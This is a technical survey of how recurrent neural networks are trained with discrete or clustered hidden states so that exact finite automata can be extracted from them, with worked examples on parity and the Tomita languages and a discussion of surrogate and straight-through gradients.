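# Training recurrent networks with discrete hidden states so that automata can be read from them

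## Recurrent networks, finite automata and what exact extraction requires

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of real numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it carries only one of a fixed number of states. Automaton extraction means building a finite automaton that reproduces a trained network's behavior. This is useful because people can do things with a small automaton that they can't do with a list of several thousand weights: draw it on a page, check it against a specification with standard software, and decide whether it is equivalent to another automaton.

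*Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, traces the link between recurrent networks and finite automata to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who described "nerve nets with circles" in 1943, and to Stephen Kleene, who recast such nets as finite automata in 1956. Those early units were either on or off. Modern units take real values because gradient descent, the usual training method, needs functions that change smoothly with the weights, but real values make it hard to read automata from the network. Since 1993, researchers have tried to solve this problem by training networks whose hidden state takes only finitely many values, or nearly so.

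### The two machines

A recurrent network consists of a start vector $h_0$ and an update function $f$, with

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ stands for the $t$-th input symbol, usually as a "one-hot" vector with a 1 in the position for that symbol and 0 elsewhere. An output function looks at the hidden state after the last symbol and accepts or rejects the string. In the simplest design, the Elman network, the update is $f(h, x) = \sigma(Vh + Wx + b)$, where $V$ and $W$ are weight matrices, $b$ is a vector of biases, and $\sigma$ is an activation function such as the sigmoid, which squeezes each coordinate into the range from 0 to 1. The second-order networks of the early 1990s multiply the hidden state by the input instead of adding the two, so that each symbol in effect selects its own weight matrix.

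Two later designs add gates, which are learned multipliers that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. The gates are part of $f$, and only the vectors carried from one step to the next matter for extraction. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) carries only the hidden state $h_t$, while an LSTM (long short-term memory network) carries $h_t$ and a second vector, the cell state $c_t$.

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has five parts: a finite set of states $Q$, a finite alphabet $\Sigma$, a start state $q_0$, a set $F$ of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives one next state for each state and symbol. It accepts a string if reading the string from $q_0$ leaves it in a state in $F$. A language is a set of strings, and it is regular if some DFA accepts exactly those strings.

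The parity language, for example, contains every string of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. Its DFA has two states, "even" and "odd", starts in "even" and accepts in "odd". Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and reading a 1 switches it. On the string 1101, the DFA moves from "even" to "odd" and back to "even", stays there on the 0, then moves to "odd" and accepts.

A DFA can have more states than its language needs. Two states are equivalent if every continuation of the input is either accepted from both or rejected from both. Minimization removes the states that no input can reach and merges the equivalent ones. To find equivalent states, a standard algorithm starts with the accepting states in one group and the rejecting states in another. It then splits any group whose members go to different groups on the same symbol, and repeats until no group splits. Minimization produces the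 smallest DFA for the language, which is unique apart from the names of its states. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, derives this uniqueness from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, with each state of the smallest DFA corresponding to one class of prefixes that have the same accepted continuations. Parity has two such classes, the prefixes with an even number of 1s and those with an odd number.

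### The Tomita languages

Most experiments on extraction use seven small regular languages that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. The definitions below follow *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022), and *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024) lists the same seven. The state counts are for the smallest DFA and include any dead state, which is a rejecting state that the DFA cannot leave on any input.

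| Language | Strings over {a, b} that belong to it | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only a's: a\* | 2 |
| 2 | repetitions of ab: (ab)\* | 3 |
| 3 | an odd run of a's is always followed by an even run of b's | 5 |
| 4 | no aaa anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of a's and an even number of b's | 4 |
| 6 | the numbers of a's and b's leave the same remainder on division by 3 | 3 |
| 7 | b\*a\*b\*a\* | 5 |

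Definitions vary slightly between papers, and some write the two symbols as 0 and 1. *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, 1993) uses a narrower fifth language, whose strings consist of an even number of blocks, each either 01 or 10. It excludes 0011, which the version in the table would accept.

The languages are popular partly because the correct automaton for each is known, so anyone can check an extracted automaton against it. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) points out that languages 1, 2 and 7 have extremely unequal numbers of member and non-member strings, while 5 and 6 are roughly balanced. A network that rejected everything would score almost perfectly on long random strings for language 1, so high accuracy means little unless the make-up of the test set is known.

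### Clustering after training, and why it is inexact

The usual approach takes an ordinary trained network and groups its hidden states afterwards. Marzouk describes three steps. The first runs the network on many strings, records the hidden vectors, and groups them with a clustering algorithm, so that each group becomes an automaton state. The second fills in the transitions by checking which group the network enters from each group on each symbol. The third minimizes the automaton. Methods differ mainly in how they form the groups. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, cut the range of each of $N$ hidden units into $q$ equal intervals, which divides the space into $q^N$ boxes. Zeng and colleagues first tried k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centers, with $k$ set generously at about 20, and then computed the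 transitions from the centers alone.

This extraction would be exact if all the vectors in a group moved to the same group on the same symbol, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* gives a one-dimensional example where this condition fails. The state is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, the update is $x \to 2x \bmod 1$, and the three groups are the three thirds of the interval. The points 0.1 and 0.3 both start in the first third, but one step later 0.1 has moved to 0.2, which is in the same third, and 0.3 has moved to 0.6, which is in the second. The automaton therefore has two possible next states from the same state, even though the system is deterministic. Smaller groups only postpone the conflict, because each step doubles the gap between nearby points. Two points 0.001 apart are about half the interval apart after nine steps. Kolen found the same behavior in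 a small recurrent network with three tanh units. A thousand starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01 lay on both sides of the output boundary by the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region that the network visits.

An extraction algorithm needs a rule for settling such conflicts. When strings are sampled randomly, Marzouk explains, the common rule is to keep the most frequent transition. Omlin and Giles use the first vector that reaches a box to represent every vector in it. Both rules produce a proper DFA, but it can differ from the network on any string that follows a discarded transition.

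A network keeps its clusters if its update pulls nearby vectors together instead of spreading them as Kolen's does. A theorem by Mike Casey connects this to a network's tolerance of noise. But many trained networks lose their clusters on long inputs, because small displacements carry over from step to step and the hidden states drift. Zeng and colleagues saw this drift in 14 of 15 networks. Experiments by Omlin and Giles show the effect on accuracy. They trained 25 networks with eight hidden units each on 1,000 strings from the language of a random ten-state DFA. The networks misclassified 0.84% of strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.6% of strings of 100 symbols.

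The automata that Omlin and Giles extracted from these networks did much better. The smallest DFA from each network that classified the whole training set correctly misclassified only 0.01% of the short strings and 0.02% of the longer ones. These DFAs recover the language well but describe the networks poorly, since network and automaton must disagree on more than 4% of strings of length 100. The extracted automaton also depends on the analyst's choice of $q$. Other values gave DFAs that fitted the training set equally well but averaged 2% errors at length 100.

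More recent evidence is more favorable to clustering but does not show that it is exact. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, examined 1,350 Elman, LSTM and GRU networks trained on 59 regular languages. They tested whether each cluster contained hidden states belonging to only one state of the correct DFA. K-means met that standard in 58% of the networks when it had eight times as many clusters as the correct DFA has states. Some of the failures may be due to the networks rather than the clustering, since the sample included any network that was at least 80% accurate. However, setting the number of clusters this way requires knowing how many states the correct DFA has, which is unknown outside such tests.

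### Three conditions for exact extraction

Extraction is exact when the automaton and the network agree on every input string, of whatever length. Three conditions are enough to secure this.

- **The network visits finitely many states.** In a strict sense every network on a real computer qualifies, because a vector of 100 numbers with 32 bits each has at most $2^{3200}$ values. The condition has practical force only when the number of visited states is small enough to list.
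- **Nothing else passes between steps.** The state must include everything that the next update depends on. A GRU satisfies this once its hidden state is discrete, and for that reason *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (2022) uses GRUs in its experiments on regular languages. In an LSTM a discrete $h_t$ is not sufficient, because $c_t$ can still carry real numbers past it.
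- **Each state and symbol give one next state.** An update that draws random numbers when the network is in use breaks this rule, and so does one that depends on the position in the string.

Induction on the number of symbols read shows that the automaton matches the network exactly. Before the first symbol, the automaton is in the state that stands for $h_0$. Suppose that after some number of symbols it is in the state that stands for the network's current vector. By construction, its transition on the next symbol follows the network's own update of that vector exactly, so the two still match after that symbol and no error builds up. The accepting states are those whose vectors the output function accepts, so the automaton and the network accept the same strings.

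Exact extraction returns a DFA that accepts the same language as the network, even if training has produced a network for the wrong language. Some methods train with soft states, which are weighted mixtures of several discrete states. For these methods, the conditions for exact extraction hold only after hardening, which replaces each mixture with a single discrete state. The automaton then describes the hardened network, whose accuracy can differ from that of the soft one.

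The Notre Dame chapter, *Recurrent Neural Networks*, proves that an Elman network corresponds to a DFA if its weights and biases are integers and its activation function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Integer inputs then produce integer outputs, so after the first step each of the $d$ hidden units must be exactly 0 or 1. The DFA has at most $2^d + 1$ states, one for each binary vector and one for the start. Both assumptions are necessary. Without the upper cut-off, units can count, and a network can recognize the strings with more 1s than 0s. That language is not regular, since the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. The result also fails with fractional weights, even with the cut-off, because a unit can then hold infinitely many different values between 0 and 1.

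### The enumeration procedure

When the three conditions hold, a plain search finds the automaton:

1. Record the start vector $h_0$ as the first state.
2. Take a recorded state that the search has not yet processed, and apply the network's update to it once for every symbol in the alphabet.
3. Write each result into the transition table. If the resulting vector is new, record it as a new state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no unprocessed state remains.
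5. Mark as accepting each state that the output function accepts, and minimize.

The search applies each symbol to each state once, so with $k$ states and $m$ symbols it needs at most $k \times m$ network updates. It doesn't require a sample of strings, a chosen number of clusters or a rule for resolving conflicts. Omlin and Giles ran essentially the same breadth-first search over their boxes. Their search was inexact only because one vector represented all the others in its box. Discrete states avoid this problem because each box contains only one vector.

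The number $k$ could be very large, since twenty binary units allow about a million states. But the search visits only the states that some string reaches, and these may be few. One worked example in the Notre Dame chapter has two binary units, and its full conversion table lists five states. Its start vector is (1, 0), and both input symbols lead from (1, 0) back to (1, 0), so a search from the start would stop after two updates with one vector on its list.

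### Parity by hand

A network for parity shows the whole procedure. The next parity bit is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the current parity bit and the input, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A single threshold unit, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum exceeds a limit and 0 otherwise, cannot compute XOR. Grosse and Srivastava (2015), in *CSC321 Lecture 9 Recurrent neural nets*, therefore suggest two hidden units, one for AND and one for OR, so that XOR can be computed as "OR but not AND".

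Grosse, in *CSC321 Lecture 15*, tabulates this design with an output unit that feeds the parity bit back to the hidden units. A small change lets the hidden units do all the carrying. Let $u$ be the AND unit and $v$ the OR unit. The parity so far is $v - u$, which is 0 for the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 1 for (0, 1). With input $x$, the new values are

- $u' = 1$ if $(v - u) + x > 1.5$, and 0 otherwise;
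- $v' = 1$ if $(v - u) + x > 0.5$, and 0 otherwise.

The network starts at (0, 0) and accepts when $v - u = 1$. All three conditions hold because two binary units have at most four joint values, the network carries only $u$ and $v$ from one step to the next, and the update is deterministic.

The search begins with (0, 0). On input 0 the sum is 0, so the network stays at (0, 0). On input 1 the sum is 1, which turns on only $v$, so the search adds (0, 1) to its list. From (0, 1), input 0 gives a sum of 1 and leads back to (0, 1). Input 1 gives a sum of 2 and turns on both units, so the search adds (1, 1). At (1, 1) the difference $v - u$ is 0, as it was at (0, 0), so input 0 leads to (0, 0) and input 1 to (0, 1). Both vectors are already on the list, so the search ends after six updates, one for each pair of the three states and two symbols.

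| State (u, v) | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | reject |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | accept |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | reject |

The fourth vector, (1, 0), never appears. It would mean that AND is true while OR is false.

Minimization starts with the groups {(0, 1)} and {(0, 0), (1, 1)}. The rows for (0, 0) and (1, 1) are identical, so no symbol splits the larger group, and the two vectors merge into the state "even". The remaining vector is "odd". Reading a 0 preserves the state and reading a 1 switches it, which gives the two-state DFA for parity. The network had a redundant state because it represents an even count in two ways. When the count is even, the AND unit is on if a 1 has just completed a pair, and both units are off otherwise. No later accept-or-reject decision depends on this difference.

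### Cost and faithfulness

If a trained network meets the three conditions, extracting an automaton from it is routine. The difficult part is training a network to meet them, which raises two questions.

Making a network's hidden states discrete can cause training runs to fail, slow training or lower the final score. A step function has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot work on it directly, and every method needs some way around this. In 1996, Omlin and Giles discussed the first two methods for training networks with discrete states, one by Zeng and colleagues and the other by Das and Mozer. They wrote that both methods had improved generalization, but that neither paper had addressed whether a DFA that an ordinary network learns easily might be harder to learn with discrete states. On tasks that no small automaton can solve, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable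 however good the training method is.

The other question is whether discrete training reveals the solution that an ordinary network would have learned or produces a different one. Kolen explains that this matters to someone who wants to understand how recurrent networks work, because a network forced into discrete states may no longer be an example of what they are studying. It doesn't matter to an engineer who trains a network only to obtain an automaton and will discard the network afterwards.

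The minimized automaton doesn't show how a network solves its task. Every network that recognizes parity correctly yields the same two-state DFA, whether it uses two vectors, three, or a continuous cloud that some clustering method has divided correctly. Evidence about how the network works has to come from the states before minimization. Where k-means separated the states of ordinary networks perfectly, Muškardin and colleagues found that the networks had learned more states than the smallest DFA needs.

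## Binary hidden units trained with a surrogate gradient

In 1993 Zheng Zeng, Rodney Goodman and Padhraic Smyth published the first method for training a recurrent network with discrete states. They put a threshold on every hidden unit so that it could output only two values. A threshold has no useful gradient, so during training they replaced it with the slope of a smooth function. Many later methods for training discrete networks use the same substitution.

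### Two networks switched by the input

The method starts from the second-order network. If $S_j$ stands for the hidden units and $I_k$ for the one-hot input, each unit computes

$$S_i^t = f\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, S_j^{t-1} I_k^t\Big),$$

where $f$ is the sigmoid. Only one $I_k$ equals 1 at any step, so the sum over $k$ keeps a single term. Zeng and colleagues therefore draw the network as two ordinary networks, net0 and net1, that share their hidden units. An input of 0 switches on net0, an input of 1 switches on net1, and whichever is on computes the next hidden state from the current one. With four hidden units, each of the two networks has 16 weights. One hidden unit doubles as the output: it should end near 1 after a legal string and near 0 after an illegal one.

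The group found that this design learned regular languages more easily than the Elman network did. Second-order updates later became uncommon, but *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses them again for tasks that amount to simulating a finite automaton.

The test languages were Tomita 1, 4 and 7, the narrower version of Tomita 5, and a toy vending machine that accepts a sequence of nickels, dimes and quarters once the total exceeds 30 cents. Each training set held 100 to 300 random strings, with lengths spread evenly from 1 to a maximum between 10 and 20. Four or five hidden units were enough to learn automata with two to seven states, and training took fewer than 500 passes through the training set. Zeng and colleagues presented the whole set from the start, whereas Omlin and Giles began with short strings and gradually added longer ones.

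### How the clusters merge

Before changing the network, the group recorded its hidden states during ordinary training. Their main example is a network with four hidden units, trained on Tomita 4 with 100 strings of up to 15 symbols. After 52 epochs it classified every training string correctly, and its hidden states lay in well-separated clusters. When they tested it on strings of up to 50 symbols, the hidden states stayed in their clusters until about the fifteenth symbol, then began to spread out along curves until the clusters were indistinguishable.

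This happened in 14 of 15 networks. The count excludes the vending machine, where every long string is legal, so a network does not have to keep tracking the total.

Omlin and Giles also trained networks for their ten-state DFA on smaller training sets and tested them on longer strings. The table gives the average errors.

| Training strings | Error, up to 15 symbols | Error, 100 symbols | Error, 1,000 symbols |
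|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84% | 4.61% | 4.59% |
| 700 | 1.63% | 7.07% | 7.68% |
| 300 | 9.74% | 26.23% | 25.89% |

The error rises sharply between 15 and 100 symbols and then barely changes. Drift accounts for only part of the error, especially in the bottom row, because a network trained on few strings may have learned the wrong language.

Later work shows that the problem isn't inherent in representing discrete states by real numbers, although Zeng and colleagues thought it could be. In a separate paper, Omlin and Giles proved that a simple algorithm can construct a second-order sigmoid network that classifies strings of any length correctly. Their proof concerns networks with weights set by design, but trained networks can also be stable over long inputs. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, trained networks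 on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested them on up to 1,000. The tasks were parity, counting modulo 6, and tracking the order of three objects as the input rearranges them. An Elman network with tanh units was still at least 90% accurate at 1,000 symbols on all three tasks. When the researchers added noise to its hidden state, the disturbance shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps.

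Most of the newer architectures they tested did worse, and a theorem in the same paper explains why. In these architectures the update is affine for any given input, meaning it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a vector. Some runs of inputs return every automaton state to itself, as two 1s do in parity. If the affine updates over such a run return each state's vector exactly to where it was, they must also preserve the full size of any displacement along the directions that separate those vectors. A tanh or sigmoid unit can shrink such displacements because its slope depends on the hidden state.

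Drift is therefore common in trained analog networks, but it can be avoided. The tanh result is for the best of many configurations and three random seeds, and 90% accuracy is well short of exact agreement with a DFA. A threshold removes drift from every network.

### Thresholding a finished network

One shortcut is to train an ordinary network and then round its hidden units to 0 or 1 at every step. When Zeng and colleagues tried this on their Tomita 4 network, its accuracy on the training set fell from 100% to 85%, and the results were even worse on longer strings. For comparison, a network that accepted every string would score about 62% on random strings of 1 to 15 symbols.

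Rounding fails because ordinary training can place the clusters anywhere. Suppose one cluster lies around (0.6, 0.3) and another around (0.9, 0.1). Rounding sends both to (1, 0), which merges two states that the network must keep separate. Even when only one cluster rounds to a given corner, rounding changes its activations to values that the weights weren't trained to continue from. The threshold has to be present during training so that the weights adapt to it.

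### Training with the threshold in place

In the new network each hidden unit has two values, an analog value $h$ and a thresholded copy $S$:

$$h_i^t = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}^{x_t} S_j^{t-1}\Big), \qquad S_i^t = D(h_i^t) = \begin{cases} 0.8 & \text{if } h_i^t \ge 0.5 \\ 0.2 & \text{if } h_i^t < 0.5. \end{cases}$$

Here $w_{ij}^{x_t}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ in the network that the current input selects. Only $S$ feeds back into the next step. As a side effect, using 0.2 instead of 0 for "off" lets training control what follows the vector with every unit off. The update has no bias term, so with 0 that vector would give every unit a sum of 0, whatever the weights.

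After training, the sigmoid is unnecessary. It exceeds 0.5 exactly when the sum inside it is positive, so the network can compare the sum with 0.

During training, the sigmoid supplies the gradient that the threshold lacks. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993) call this a "pseudo-gradient" rule in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*. The forward pass uses the thresholded values, but the gradient calculation replaces the slope of the threshold with the slope of the sigmoid, $f' = h(1-h)$. This slope is 0.25 when a unit's summed input is 0 and about 0.02 when it is 4, so units far from their threshold are corrected much less than units close to it.

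To apply the rule to a whole string, let $p_i^t$ be the estimated effect of one particular weight on unit $i$ at step $t$. The estimate passes forward from step to step:

$$p_i^t = f'(a_i^t)\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}^{x_t}\, p_j^{t-1} + s_i^t\Big),$$

where $a_i^t$ is the sum inside the sigmoid. The term $s_i^t$ covers the weight's direct effect at this step. It equals the thresholded value that the weight multiplies if the weight feeds unit $i$ and belongs to the active network, and 0 otherwise. At the end of the string, the update multiplies the estimate for the output unit by that unit's error.

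### One update by hand

This example of the arithmetic uses a single unit as both state and output. The unit starts at $S^0 = 0.8$ and reads a single 1. The string "1" is legal, so the target is 0.8. The weight in net1 is $w = -0.5$, the learning rate is 1, and the error is $\frac{1}{2}(S - 0.8)^2$.

The sum is $-0.5 \times 0.8 = -0.4$, the sigmoid gives $h = 0.401$, and the threshold turns this into $S = 0.2$. The unit has rejected a legal string, with an error of 0.18. The true gradient is zero, since a slightly different weight would still give $S = 0.2$. The surrogate gradient is

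$$(S - 0.8)\times h(1-h) \times S^0 = -0.6 \times 0.240 \times 0.8 = -0.115.$$

Gradient descent subtracts this from the weight, which rises to $-0.385$. Repeating the calculation gives the following values.

| Updates made | Weight | Sum | h | S | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | −0.400 | 0.401 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 1 | −0.385 | −0.308 | 0.424 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 4 | −0.029 | −0.023 | 0.494 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
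| 5 | 0.091 | 0.073 | 0.518 | 0.8 | 0 |

The first four updates do not reduce the error. The fifth moves the sum past zero, which eliminates the error. The surrogate gradient is then exactly zero because $S$ equals its target, so the weight stops changing.

### Why the gradient is biased

A gradient estimate is biased if its average differs from the true gradient. Any useful estimate for a fixed threshold must be biased, because the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. A biased estimate can still work in practice if it points towards weights with a lower error.

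Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, compare a unit that has a fixed threshold with a random version of it that outputs 1 with probability $f(a)$ and 0 otherwise. The random unit's average output is the smooth function $f(a)$, so for a single unit, the surrogate slope $f'(a)$ is the exact slope of that average.

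This equivalence breaks down when one thresholded unit feeds another. Gygax and Zenke demonstrate the problem with a small network in which a weight affects the output along two paths, one that raises the output and one that lowers it. They use a very steep sigmoid instead of a true threshold, so that a genuine gradient exists, and a sigmoid a quarter as steep as the surrogate. With their published parameters, and leaving out a common positive factor, the sums are

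- true gradient: $0.05 \times 0.070 - 0.1 \times 0.007 = +0.003$;
- surrogate gradient: $0.05 \times 0.227 - 0.1 \times 0.173 = -0.006$.

The unit on the second path is far from its threshold, so it contributes little under the steep function. The flatter surrogate gives that path too much influence and flips the sign of the total, so an update based on it would change the weight in the wrong direction. Recurrent networks are especially prone to this kind of error because the estimate for a string of 15 symbols passes through 15 layers of thresholds.

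In the same paper, Gygax and Zenke showed numerically that surrogate gradients are not the gradient of any fixed loss function. They added up the surrogate gradient around a closed loop in weight space and got a nonzero total. A true gradient would sum to zero, just as a walk that ends where it began has no net climb. This contradicts the suggestion in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) that the surrogate can be thought of as the gradient of a "virtual" loss function that nobody computes explicitly. It also means that the usual arguments that gradient descent converges don't apply to surrogate updates.

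### The straight-through estimator

The modern form of this rule is the straight-through estimator, which treats the threshold as the identity function on the backward pass, so the gradient passes through unchanged. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, gave it that name and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They also tried multiplying the gradient by the slope of the sigmoid, as Zeng's group had done twenty years earlier, although they do not cite that work. Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, trace the idea to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron algorithm of the 1950s.

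In current software the estimator takes one line:

$$S = h + \text{stopgrad}\big(D(h) - h\big).$$

The stopgrad operator leaves a value unchanged on the forward pass and treats it as a constant on the backward pass. The forward value is therefore exactly $D(h)$, while the gradient is that of $h$. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the same technique to simulate discrete random events exactly and still train by gradient descent.

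Bengio and colleagues got better results without the sigmoid slope. On handwritten digits, their plain straight-through network had a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the seven networks they compared. It's unclear whether the plain version would also have been better for Zeng's networks, because the digit experiment used a feedforward network. Thresholds switched parts of that network on and off, but no gradient had to pass through a long chain of thresholds.

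Theory also suggests that the choice of surrogate matters. Yin and colleagues analyze a two-layer network with binary units and normally distributed inputs. They prove that training converges if the surrogate is the slope of a ReLU (0 for negative inputs, 1 for positive ones) or of a ReLU with an upper limit. With the identity, training can be unstable near certain local minima because the estimated gradient doesn't vanish there. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, reaches a more favorable result for the identity under different assumptions, in a regime where the update coincides exactly with a standard method for minimizing a convex function. *Beyond Discreteness* (2025) finds that binary weights repeatedly reach the optimum and leave it when some training labels are wrong.

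All three analyses concern two-layer feedforward networks, so none guarantees that the method will work on a recurrent one. People use the estimator because it has worked in practice. Li (2026), in *Q-MINO*, still describes it as a widely used heuristic for training networks with low-precision numbers. The paper also notes that the estimator's updates become noisy when each number has very few bits, and a binary hidden unit has only one.

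### Results and the 30% figure

Zeng and colleagues trained the thresholded network on Tomita 4 with the same network size and training-set parameters as before. It learned the training set after 27 epochs. The recorded hidden states included six of the 16 vectors that four binary units allow. From these vectors they read a six-state automaton, which minimized to four states and matched the correct DFA for Tomita 4. They report similar results for the other languages.

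The extracted automata were also much smaller than those k-means had produced from ordinary networks. Both methods led to the correct minimal automata, but the smaller automata are easier to study before minimization, and binary units remove the need to choose $k$.

The thresholded hidden states cannot drift, so the trained network behaves the same way as its automaton even on a string of a million symbols. Zeng and colleagues write that a network that has learned the automaton will always classify strings correctly. This holds only if the automaton is the right one. If it isn't, the network will make the same errors as the automaton, however long the string.

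On average, the discrete networks took 30% more epochs to train than the analog ones. In the plotted Tomita 4 runs, however, the discrete network took 27 epochs and the analog one took 52, so the number of epochs evidently varied a great deal between runs.

The 30% also depends on when each kind of training stopped. An analog network stopped once its error on every string was below 0.2, while a discrete network had to reach zero error on every string. Because the output unit of a discrete network has only two possible values, zero error means only that it classifies every string correctly, and an analog value of 0.51 after a legal string is enough for that. If the tolerance of 0.2 refers to the distance from the target, an analog network had to reach at least 0.8 after the same string. A tighter tolerance would have lengthened analog training and narrowed the gap. Zeng and colleagues attach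 the figure to "this specific error tolerance level".

The figure partly answers the objection by Omlin and Giles that discrete states might make some automata harder to learn, since the extra training seems moderate for automata of up to seven states. But the conference paper gives no failure rate for either kind of network, and an average number of epochs is of little use if some discrete runs never finish. Das and Mozer later reran the method as a baseline for their own.

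### Is the extraction exact?

The trained network meets all three conditions for exact extraction.

- **Finitely many states.** Each of the $N$ hidden units is either 0.8 or 0.2, so the network has at most $2^N$ hidden states.
- **Nothing else passes between steps.** The analog value $h$ exists only within a step. The next update uses $S$ alone.
- **One next state for each state and symbol.** The update compares a fixed sum with a fixed threshold and involves no random numbers.

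The network also needs no step after training to make its hidden units binary, because the forward pass used the threshold from the first epoch and only the backward pass used the sigmoid.

In the original procedure, Zeng and colleagues collected the states by recording the vectors that appeared, but this can miss states that only longer strings reach. Computing both transitions from every recorded vector reveals whether any states are missing, because at least one transition would then lead to an unrecorded vector. The enumeration procedure does this check automatically.

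Threshold training produced a different solution from ordinary training at the level of hidden states, although both networks yield the same minimal automaton for Tomita 4. The drop to 85% after rounding is better evidence than the shared automaton, because it shows that the ordinary network's states did not lie where a threshold could separate them.

### Adding a discrete stack

A finite automaton cannot check whether brackets balance, because the number of open brackets has no upper limit. Languages of this kind are context-free, and recognizing them takes a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack. At each step, the machine can put a symbol on top of the stack or remove the top one.

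Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1994), in *Discrete recurrent neural networks for grammatical inference*, added an external stack of discrete symbols to their thresholded network. They extended the pseudo-gradient rule to the stack and used an error function with separate parts for different situations in learning. The stack's contents pass from step to step and can grow without limit, so the result is no longer a DFA. But the network still has finitely many states, and the rules for each combination of state, input symbol and top stack symbol fit in a finite table.

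The networks learned some simple pushdown automata, and those that succeeded classified unseen strings of any length correctly. Others overfitted their training strings or never converged.

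## Clustering hidden states with a Gaussian mixture during training

*A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* (Das and Mozer, 1993) proposed that the network should learn where its discrete states lie, whereas binary units restrict them to the corners of a hypercube before training starts. Its system, DOLCE (dynamic on-line clustering and state extraction), puts a clustering module between the hidden layer and everything that uses its output. The module replaces each hidden state with a soft state, a weighted average of learned centroids. As the training error falls, the soft state moves closer to a single centroid.

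The design addresses a weakness in each of the two existing approaches. Clustering after training cannot influence the weights, and applying thresholds during training leaves gradient descent without a useful gradient. *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2006) traces the idea of training a network to form clusters to a 1991 paper by S. Das and R. Das. DOLCE develops this idea further.

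### Hidden states as noisy copies of true states

Das and Mozer assume that the task needs only a finite set of true states $c_1, \dots, c_K$, each a point in hidden-state space. They treat every hidden state $h$ that the network produces as one of these points plus Gaussian noise. They attribute the noise to inaccurate weights and assume that it shrinks as training improves them.

These assumptions give a probability density for the hidden states, called a Gaussian mixture:

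$$p(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i\,\frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma_i^2)^{H/2}}\exp\Big(-\frac{\|h-c_i\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\Big).$$

Here $H$ is the number of hidden units, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the noise around $c_i$, and $q_i$ is the prior probability of true state $i$, before observing $h$. The density has one bell-shaped bump for each true state.

"Noise" is a loose term here, because the network is deterministic and the same string always produces the same displacement. The Gaussian describes how hidden states scatter around a centroid over many strings. Mozer, Kazakov and Lindsey later returned to the idea that inaccurate weights act like noise in *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), but their network removes noise from the hidden state without making it discrete.

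### The soft state

Given a hidden state $h$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability that noise has displaced it from true state $i$:

$$p(i \mid h) = \frac{q_i\,\sigma_i^{-H}\exp\big(-\|h-c_i\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_j q_j\,\sigma_j^{-H}\exp\big(-\|h-c_j\|^2/2\sigma_j^2\big)}.$$

The obvious way to remove the noise is to replace $h$ with the centroid that has the highest posterior probability. Statisticians call this the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate. It is a step function of $h$, so it has the same zero gradient as a threshold. DOLCE therefore trains with the average of all the centroids, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

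$$\hat h = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p(i \mid h)\, c_i.$$

The output unit and the next update both receive $\hat h$ instead of $h$. If the mixture model were correct, $\hat h$ would be the estimate of the true state with the smallest expected squared error.

The posterior becomes simpler when all the priors are equal and all the variances have the same value $\sigma^2$. The factors $q_i$ and $\sigma_i^{-H}$ are then the same in every term and cancel, which leaves

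$$p(i \mid h) = \frac{\exp\big(-\|h-c_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(-\|h-c_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}.$$

This is a softmax, a function that exponentiates each score in a list and divides each result by the sum of the results. The scores are the negative squared distances to the centroids, and $2\sigma^2$ is the temperature. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang and Niepert, 2019) uses a similar softmax over learned centroids, with a fixed temperature and, in one variant, plain distances instead of squared ones.

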